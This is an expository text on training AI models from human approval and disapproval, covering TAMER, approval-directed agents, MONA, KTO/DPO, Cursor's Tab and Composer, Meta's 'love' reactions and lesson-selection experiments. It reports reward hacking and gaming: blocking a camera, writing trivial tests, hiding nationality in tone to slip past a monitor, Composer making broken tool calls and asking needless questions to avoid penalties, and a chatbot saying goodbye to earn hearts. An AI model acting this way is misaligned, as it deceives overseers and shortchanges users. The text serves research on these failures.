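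Some researchers leave the work of looking ahead to the operator because they expect people to judge an action by its consequences anyway. A learner that adds up these judgments over future steps counts the same foresight repeatedly.

Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, tested a discount factor of 0 for approval in a task with two kinds of feedback. The simulated car lost one point for every step it took to climb the hill, and a person also approved or disapproved of its moves. The researchers compared two ways of combining them:

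- **Adding approval to the reward.** The learner maximizes the long-run total of R + w × Ĥ, where R is the programmed reward, Ĥ is the predicted signal and w is a weight.
- **Using approval only to choose.** The learner estimates the long-run total Q from R alone, then takes the action with the highest Q + w × Ĥ.

The second method gives approval a discount factor of 0 while the programmed reward keeps its discount factor of 1. It consistently did better than the same learner without a trainer, whether training began immediately or after 20 or 60 attempts. Adding approval to the reward also helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 attempts after the trainer stopped and took about another 100 to recover. Knox and colleagues trace the collapse to the learner's estimates of future approval, which kept spreading from one situation to the next after the trainer stopped.

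Both trainers were members of the research team, so the experiment doesn't show how well ordinary people look ahead. If an operator approves of whatever seems helpful at the moment, a learner with a discount factor of 0 will learn to do only that.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar rule for much more capable systems. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its operator would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, perhaps for a few hours, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. TAMER instead predicts the signal a person would give within a second or so.

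He offered this as an alternative to giving a powerful system a goal and letting the system work out how to reach it. A system with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it skillfully, resist correction and hide what it was doing. An approval-directed agent should fail more mildly, because if the operator rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly and somebody notices. The agent can also correct its own design, because replacing a faulty part is an action the operator can approve.

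Another reason is that the operator doesn't have to be able to judge the entire future. Christiano suggested starting with a simple agent and an ordinary person, then using approved agents to help that person judge more capable ones. In a later version of the proposal, the agent usually acts without review, but occasionally submits an action for the operator to score from −1 to 1. Other agents help the operator, including one that looks for faults in the action.

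The drawback is that an action must look good to both the agent and the operator. In chess, the agent would pass over a winning move if the operator still considered it a blunder after long thought.

The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano gives the example of an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes that the operator knows whether the bridge is safe. If the operator always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so the agent crosses. Suppose the operator instead gave turning back 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe, because a detour is only a minor inconvenience. The agent would then turn back. An operator with only two buttons can't show that one mistake is much worse than another.

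Critics of the proposal object that a wide enough search will find actions that win approval by misleading the operator. For example, a computer could show a simulated operator a description of every possible action and pick the one with the highest rating. Among so many descriptions, some would persuade the operator of almost anything, and the search would pick one of those. Defenders have given several replies.

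One suggestion is that the agent should search over single actions rather than long sequences, because a sequence can gradually wear down a person's judgment, while a single action has to win approval by itself. This helps only if the actions are small, since a single action may be a program of ten thousand lines, which leaves plenty of room to hide something.

Another reply is that the persuasion happens when the simulated operator reads the description, so carrying out the action need not be harmful. That may be true, but there is no particular reason to expect an action chosen for its persuasive description to be useful.

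The most important reply is that the judge should be more capable than the process that proposes actions, so Christiano wants other agents to help review them. But defenders concede that even a simple process will find actions the operator misjudges if it searches far enough. Christiano also withdrew one safeguard, in which a slightly weaker program would filter what the agents told the operator, because the stronger agents might learn to get messages past it.

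Christiano has also suggested that the operator approve or disapprove of the agent's reasoning. An agent that needed approval for every step of thought wouldn't search for weaknesses in the rating system, because the operator would disapprove. Critics answer that the operator can misjudge a step of reasoning as easily as an action. When Christiano made the suggestion, nobody knew how to train a neural network this way. The objection therefore still stands against a powerful search, and the replies are mainly reasons to keep the search narrow and the judge well supported.

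### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and tested it. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns a high reward through behaviour its designer wouldn't want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, none of which earns the reward without the others. Such plans are hard to recognize, and an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one.

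An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses its action to maximize the discounted total of this step's reward and all later ones. A MONA learner maximizes only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the operator's estimate of how much this step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A step that makes a later hack possible gains nothing from that hack. It pays only if the operator can see a reason to approve of it now.

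The mathematics is the same as TAMER's discount factor of 0, but the purpose is different. Knox and Stone wanted to stop the learner from treating people's praise as a sum to maximize, while Farquhar and colleagues want to stop it from discovering plans that people can't judge. MONA is also stricter about the operator, who must judge an action without waiting to see how it turns out. The owner of the filing assistant could approve of searching the travel folder because receipts are likely to be there, but not because the finished report had a pleasing total.

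The simplest of the three test settings, Camera Dropbox, is closely related to the charger problem. A learner on a grid has to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the task ends when it detects a box going in. There are two boxes, so a far-sighted learner can block the camera with one and then push both into the hole. As with positive circuits, the learner earns more points by keeping the task from ending. The fully short-sighted MONA learner pushed in one box as intended, while learners with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

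*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduced this contrast, with a hacking rate of 91.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% for MONA with ideal approval. Farquhar's team also started MONA training from a policy that already blocked the camera, and the training removed that behavior.

The other two settings used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote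 better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it explored.

In the last setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

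Models trained either way almost never triggered the monitor, with penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. But the ordinary model scored higher than any model could without information about the applicant's nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

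The monitor may not have caused the secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. That makes the experiment weaker evidence that monitoring teaches models to hide things, but it doesn't affect the comparison with MONA. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the loan decision could influence how the model wrote the summary.

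### What the approval may depend on

The loan experiment also shows how easily MONA's protection can disappear. In another version, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the scored result determined the summary's approval. The training was still short-sighted, but the model again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. When approval depends on results, a hack that produces good results can earn approval.

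Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways an operator could arrive at an approval score. Among the safest, they include these:

1. The operator imagines completing the task personally and approves of steps that would help. This limits the learner to plans the operator could carry out.
2. The operator predicts how useful the step will be if the learner carries on, without seeing what it does next. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than making one.
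3. The operator asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. The danger is that traders in a market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and never mention why.

At the unsafe end, the operator lets the learner finish the task in the real world and bases approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Approval doesn't have to reflect perfect foresight. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the learner needed to plan several steps ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera. In a real task, however, nobody would know in advance which horizon was safe. Such a horizon counts rewards within a fixed number of steps fully or almost fully and ignores later ones, whereas a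 discount factor gives rewards gradually less weight the further away they are, without ever cutting them off.

### What short-sighted training costs

A learner trained with MONA gives up bad plans, but also good ones whose value the operator can't see. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An operator approving moves one at a time would probably have rejected it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling move may be brilliant or a hack, and the operator often can't tell which.

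For this reason, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised improving monitoring first and using MONA where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. For example, if a scanner catches a learner sending malicious code, the learner may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even if the operator had never thought of that trick.

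MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as flattering the user in a single reply. In the programming task, the model could have listed the expected answer to each test in its code. Because the approval for the current step still counts, the learner can still gain approval by making that step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the operator can judge accurately. For the expense report, the owner might approve each search and each list of receipts separately, which would take many more verdicts than a single "good" or "bad" at the end.

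## Training language models on accept and reject signals

MONA requires an operator who will judge one step after another. Most people who use a language model won't do that, but they often show approval or disapproval as they work, by pressing thumbs-up, ignoring a suggestion, or undoing an edit. Companies now train large models on these signals. A single yes or no per output is enough to change how a model behaves, but training on these signals can also change outputs that nobody judged.

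### One verdict per reply

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chatbots on comparisons, takes two replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. An owner who presses "bad" on one reply hasn't supplied such a pair. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a method that needs only a verdict on each reply. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

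Both methods compare the model with a frozen copy from before this stage of training. For a prompt x and a reply y, they calculate

r(x,y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the probability from the current model and π_ref the probability from the frozen copy. If training has doubled a reply's probability, r is 0.69. If training has halved it, r is −0.69.

For each pair, DPO tries to make this loss small:

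−log σ(β × (r of the preferred reply − r of the rejected reply)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β affects how far the model moves from the frozen copy. KTO has a separate loss for each kind of verdict:

- approved reply: λ_D × (1 − σ(β × (r − z₀)))
- rejected reply: λ_U × (1 − σ(β × (z₀ − r)))

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much approvals and disapprovals count. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own replies. An approved reply should gain more probability than the model's replies in general, and a rejected one should gain less. COACH similarly evaluates an action relative to the learner's usual behaviour. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the reply to a different prompt. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, the model's score on a set of school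 maths problems fell by 4 points.

The two losses also differ in how strongly a surprising verdict updates the model. The table shows the strength of the update under each loss, depending on how closely the model already matches the verdict. The number in each heading is the quantity inside σ.

| | Strongly disagrees (−4) | Undecided (0) | Strongly agrees (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
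| KTO | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

DPO makes its largest updates on examples where the model disagrees most with the operator. KTO nearly ignores those examples, which helps if the operator pressed the wrong button but hurts if the verdict was correct and hard to learn. This protection against mistaken verdicts develops only during training, because r starts at 0 for every reply and a mistaken verdict initially counts as much as any other.

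Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. On the maths problems, one model scored 53.5 after KTO and 40.0 after DPO. In another test, they trained a model with KTO on only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error were nearly 4 points, so KTO did at least about as well with much less data.

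However, most of these verdicts began as comparisons. The researchers labelled the preferred reply "good" and the other "bad", even though both might have been good or both bad. Real users can reject both replies, which a comparison can't record, but they also make the kinds of mistakes described earlier.

KTO can handle unequal numbers of approvals and disapprovals if the designer adjusts their weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the approvals 1 to 1.5 times that of the disapprovals. If an owner approves 700 replies and rejects 300, and each approval has a weight λ_D of 1, then each disapproval should have a weight λ_U between about 1.6 and 2.3. With weights chosen this way, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded 90% of the approved replies. For tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing abusive language, they suggest giving disapprovals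 more weight.

When users disagree, KTO with equal weights favours the reply that the majority prefers. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can instead favour the minority's choice. But they warn that following the majority conflicts with many ideas of fairness.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor's code editor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change after every keystroke or cursor movement. It can show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trained the model on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so there is plenty of this feedback. Bad suggestions were a problem because they interrupt people, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what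 the programmer wants next.

One solution is a separate filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot had one in 2022 that scored each suggestion from 11 features and hid those below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, using a reward that in simplified form is:

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

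If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Showing nothing gives a reward of 0, so the best policy is to show nothing when the chance is below 25%. This threshold depends on the two rewards, and would be 60% if the reward were 0.4 for acceptance and −0.6 for rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

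Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model on the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the reduction would then have come from suggestions that programmers didn't want.

Tab learned from disapproval when to make a suggestion, though nobody wrote down the condition for doing so. The early rule-learning programs needed a list of features from which to build such a condition. Cursor supplied only the rewards, and Tab learned during training what in the code and the programmer's recent actions predicted a rejection. The condition is spread over the model's weights, so nobody can read it or correct it directly.

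This method needs *on-policy* data, meaning outputs from the version of the model in training, because the formula for improving the policy assumes that the current policy chose the actions. Data from an older version or another source is *off-policy*. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect fresh responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

### How Composer avoided bad verdicts

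Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, the coding agent for which it also developed targeted textual feedback. Composer edits files and runs commands at a user's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens from people's use of the current version.
2. Turn their responses into rewards.
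3. Adjust the model's weights.
4. Run a set of tests to check that the new version hasn't become worse.
5. Release it if the results are good.

Keeping the model's edit can count as approval, and an unhappy reply as disapproval, so users don't have to press a feedback button. Cursor uses real people because it can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than it can simulate the programmer.

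In a comparison run among live users, the company found that Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The company doesn't give the number of users or the margins of error. The gains are modest, but a company can repeat a five-hour cycle many times.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad verdicts without doing better work. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it.

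Suppose Composer has a 20% chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6, while a broken call gets nothing. Each penalty for a failed attempt makes real attempts less likely, which can make broken calls more likely even though they are never rewarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second evasion was harder to recognize because it resembled something Cursor wants Composer to do, which is to ask the user a clarifying question when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The reward never made asking too many questions worse than editing. Cursor warns that editing would have dropped steeply if this had continued. The company noticed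 the change by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward to stabilize the rate, but it doesn't explain the new formula.

Tab gets zero reward for showing nothing, which creates the same incentive not to act, but here the incentive is useful. A programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, so a reward of zero for silence is roughly right. Someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug, however, loses time when it asks an unnecessary question. A designer who sets the reward for not acting to zero is therefore judging how much inaction inconveniences the user.

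Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they need, so each exploit works like a bug report. This is plausible for obvious failures. But a chart of editing rates exposed the excess questions, and a company has to know which measures to track to catch a problem like that.

### Training on "love" reactions

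Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on these "love" reactions. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained a classifier to predict hearts from a million examples, and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the classifier had enough of them to learn from. They counted the other examples as negative, although most users who don't give a heart probably aren't expressing any opinion. Even so, across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts.

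Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), but they differed in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
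| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. But the model also began to end conversations for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish.

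People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, which was a sign that a conversation had gone well.

The classifier also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Removing such examples from its training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias. They also found that the classifier was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, which should reduce the reward for unnecessary goodbyes. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, discussed in the next section, shows how training on user approval can go wrong on a larger scale.

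### What a "bad" does to other replies

A penalty can have side effects even when the verdict is correct. In the earlier softmax example, rejecting an unlikely folder also moved probability from the right folder to the most likely one. The same effect can occur in language models, which use softmax to choose every token from a vocabulary of many thousands. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the *squeezing effect*. When training lowers the probability of one option, much of the lost probability goes to whichever other option was already most likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected option was already very unlikely, and many of the remaining options can lose probability too.

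Ren and Sutherland tested this by training small language models with DPO on 5,000 pairs of replies. They tracked the probability of these replies and of others outside the training data, such as rephrased versions of the preferred ones. Nearly all of them became less likely, including the preferred replies. The probability shifted to the text the model produces when it always picks the most likely next token. That text's log probability rose from −113 to −63, although nobody had approved it. Ren and Sutherland think this may explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after such training.

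Before using DPO, the researchers trained the model to produce both the preferred and the rejected replies. This made the rejected replies less unlikely, so lowering their probability with DPO did less damage elsewhere. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT rated this model's answers better than those of a normally trained one 69% of the time, and Claude 60% of the time.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied *likelihood displacement*, in which a preferred reply loses probability during training. DPO only requires the gap between the preferred and rejected replies to grow, so it can succeed while both become less likely. In one experiment, they trained models to answer a single question with "No" rather than "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

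The reason lies in how models represent words, as lists of numbers. Suppose there are only two numbers, one for how affirmative a word is and one for how short it is:

| Word | Affirmative | Short | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Never | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |

Training moves the model's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.2, 1.5). A word's gain is its first number times 0.2 plus its second number times 1.5. Because "No" and "Never" are both negative, their negativity almost cancels out in the subtraction, and the model mainly learns to prefer short words. "Yes" gains even more than "No". The full update also strengthens "No" directly, but in the experiments this often wasn't enough.

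The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests. The model wrote two replies to each request, and an automatic judge preferred refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so training had to make one of the refusals less likely. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and results on new requests were similar.

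Razin and colleagues developed a score that measures how similarly the model represents two replies internally. When they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, the refusal rate rose. Word overlap would not have identified the harmful pairs. An operator comparing two acceptable replies may therefore do more harm by choosing one than by skipping the pair.

Although KTO doesn't need pairs of replies, Ethayarajh and colleagues say that approved and rejected replies can both lose probability if training changes the model too quickly. Razin and colleagues left methods like KTO for future research.

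The problem also affects GRPO, which scores several attempts at a task against their average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalties on wrong answers can leave correct ones hardly more likely than before, or less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses the same effect in models that use tools. The effect is worst when the wrong answers are unlikely or closely resemble the right ones. *ANCORA* (2026) adds that the penalty falls only on the few mistakes that were sampled, so the model learns to avoid those outputs instead of the whole class of bad ones.

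A simple penalty on an old output can also keep pushing its probability down indefinitely, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that this eventually ruins a model's behaviour unless something limits the penalty. The usual safeguards, such as stopping training early, work by partly ignoring the bad examples. KTO's loss levels off once a rejected reply has become unlikely enough, which limits the penalty in a similar way.

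### When disapproval helps

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried training on disapproval alone, using maths problems whose answers a program can check. The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each of 7,500 problems eight times per round. One version learned only from its correct solutions and another only from its wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved on a single try and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 tries.

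| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Approval only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Disapproval only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, approval at one tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on disapproval did nearly as well as GRPO on the first try and better over many tries. Training only on approval made the model repeat solutions it had already found, so it solved fewer problems in 256 tries than before training. Using both but giving approval less weight produced the best overall results. The AIME differences over 256 tries are small, since that test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

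This is consistent with the squeezing effect, because in both cases the probability taken from a rejected token goes mainly to alternatives the model already favours. Qwen's maths model already had good alternatives, since it scored 96.9% over 256 tries before training, so making wrong answers less likely made right ones more likely. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge.

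The effect of a penalty also depends on how likely the rejected output was. According to *BAPO* (2025), penalizing a likely token spreads probability more evenly, while penalizing an unlikely one concentrates it. Zhu and colleagues' model learned from its own recent answers, which tend to be likely, whereas Ren and Sutherland's models learned from replies written by others. A user's "bad" always concerns something the model has just done, so the penalty initially falls on a likely output, which is safer. If the company waits months before training on it, the model may have changed so much that the output has become unlikely. Cursor's short cycles help avoid this.

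*BAPO* favors disapproval less than Zhu and colleagues do. It argues that bad outputs can outnumber good ones so heavily that they unbalance training, and that reinforcing the good ones is often more efficient. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that penalized answers largely determine the direction in which training moves a model. The angle between their contribution and the total update averaged 28 degrees, compared with 40.5 degrees for rewarded answers. This influence could be a reason either to rely on disapproval or to limit it.

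Some wrong answers are also more useful than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites research in which a model learned much more from near misses than from random mistakes. Winston's work on arches also showed the value of near misses, but this conflicts with the finding that penalties do the most damage when right and wrong answers look alike. A near miss is probably worth using when the small difference matters, as with a single wrong step in a proof, but not when two refusals differ only in wording.

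A solution that reaches a wrong answer can still contain useful steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) trained a model to imitate 19,000 solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The model still became much better at competition maths, though it stayed 5 to 10% behind a model trained on correct solutions. GRPO would have penalized the useful steps in those solutions along with the mistakes.

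The best balance may also change during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, checked whether approval or disapproval had moved earlier versions of models towards the finished models' replies. With DPO, on prompts unlike those in training, most of this movement came from approval at first and from disapproval later. With GRPO and a related method, PPO, disapproval consistently countered the effect of approval, which may have kept the model trying alternatives.

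They then adjusted the weight of disapproval to suit each method, for example by shifting DPO gradually from approval to disapproval. The adjusted methods did better than the standard ones in every comparison, including tests of conversation, maths and tool use. Those tests used fixed datasets and automatic scoring. Live users also change how often they approve or disapprove as they get bored or their standards rise, for example, so a schedule that worked on a dataset might not work with them.

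## When approval does not match the result

Suppose the filing assistant's expense report counts a hotel bill twice, and its owner approves it. The owner may have noticed the mistake but wanted to be polite, may have believed the total was right because they didn't have the receipts, or may have just liked the cheerful summary. The assistant receives the same "good" in each case, and training on it makes the mistake more likely.

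Policy shaping and similar methods allow for some mistaken approval and disapproval, but they assume the mistakes are random and cancel out over many signals. An operator who is being polite, lacks information or likes flattery approves the same kinds of failure repeatedly, so these mistakes don't cancel out.

### Lessons chosen every night

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied how such errors build up when a model learns from its own daily work. Small language models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, attempted 30 tasks a day. After each attempt, a simulated user reacted in words, and a judge decided whether the attempt was good enough to learn from. Each night, training made the model more likely to repeat the accepted attempts, and the updated model attempted the next day's tasks. Kongsilp did 127 of these runs, called "lives", and the longest lasted a year.

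Most runs used WebShop, the simulated shopping site, where a purchase scores from 0 to 1 based on how well the product matches the request. An attempt ends with a purchase or after 15 steps. The exam score was the average, out of 100, on 50 requests that the model never learned from. In the first experiment, the users reacted plainly to the outcome, and the runs differed in who or what chose the lessons.

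| Who or what chose the lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

When work was judged by its true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work also improved at first, to an average of 55 by day 7, but then lost most of the gain. Five models that judged themselves after hearing the user averaged 5 at the end of a full year, and three of them scored 0.

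The models mainly learned to finish a purchase, a simple habit that takes few lessons to learn or unlearn. Before training, they bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and ran out of steps in most of the others. After two weeks of lessons chosen by the true outcome, they bought something in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before.

### Thanks for trying

Kongsilp then made the shoppers more realistic. Besides praising and complaining, they also gave vague replies, moved on without comment, or gave up politely. A separate small model, the reader, classified each reaction as approval, disapproval, or unclear. Its input included the request and what the shopper said and did next, but not the shopping model's work. Only approved attempts became lessons.

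Two of the five models trained this way reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one episode, a shopper asked for men's loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this reply the top score with 92% confidence. On the first night, each of the three models that collapsed had learned from one to three episodes in which the model gave up like this.

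The damage then sustained itself because a model that has stopped buying produces almost only failures, so any attempt the reader accepts is likely to be another failure. In the three ruined runs, 96 to 100% of lessons came from failed attempts. Similarly, one wrong press could permanently eliminate the correct rule from a version space.

The next version of the reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result and, if so, estimated how good the result was. It did not count thanks for the effort, sarcasm or silence as clear verdicts, so the model learned nothing from them. On 2,622 recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances it recognized also fell, from 70% to 59%.

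With this stricter reader, four of the five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then dropped to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. The models trained on the true outcome still averaged 61.8.

Kongsilp does not establish what caused the fading. The stricter reader accepted only about 2 lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true outcome. Scarcity alone can't easily explain the fading, because four of five models kept their gains with an earlier reader that accepted at most seven lessons in two weeks. But those runs ended on day 14, before the fading would have shown.

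Repetition may have contributed to the decline. Each night's training also replayed the latest 40 to 50 lessons. A lesson stays in that set for about three weeks at 2 lessons a day, but only two or three nights at 20 a day. The models that declined therefore trained repeatedly on the same few purchases. Limiting the true outcome to 2 lessons a day, as Kongsilp suggests, would test whether scarcity or repetition is enough to cause the decline.

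### Customers who couldn't see the result

Even a system that read users' reactions perfectly would fail if the users didn't know what had happened. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service job in which a model changes bookings and orders in a database. Another language model plays the customer and sees only the conversation. One customer asked for all upcoming flights to be cancelled. The customer-service model didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it warmly, and the system reading the reactions accepted the conversation with 99% confidence.

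The reader interpreted the customer correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

When successes are rare, even fairly accurate approval can produce bad lessons. In a check before training, the reader accepted 50% of completed retail tasks and only 6% of failed ones. Suppose the model completes 110 of 1,000 retail tasks, which is about the larger model's starting rate. The reader would accept 55 of the 110 successes and about 53 of the 890 failures, so about half of its approvals would be wrong.

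Approval was misleading on airline tasks, where the reader accepted 30% of failed tasks but only 6% of completed ones. Some of these tasks require the model to refuse a request, and customers probably don't thank it for refusing. A learner that follows their approval will learn to grant requests it should refuse, or to claim that it has granted them.

Selecting lessons by the true outcome didn't guarantee improvement either. The larger model's overall score still fell from 23% to 13%. Nearly three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The narrow range of lessons is a plausible explanation for the overall drop, but three runs per condition and no untrained model for comparison are too little to confirm it.

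### How much the failed lessons explain

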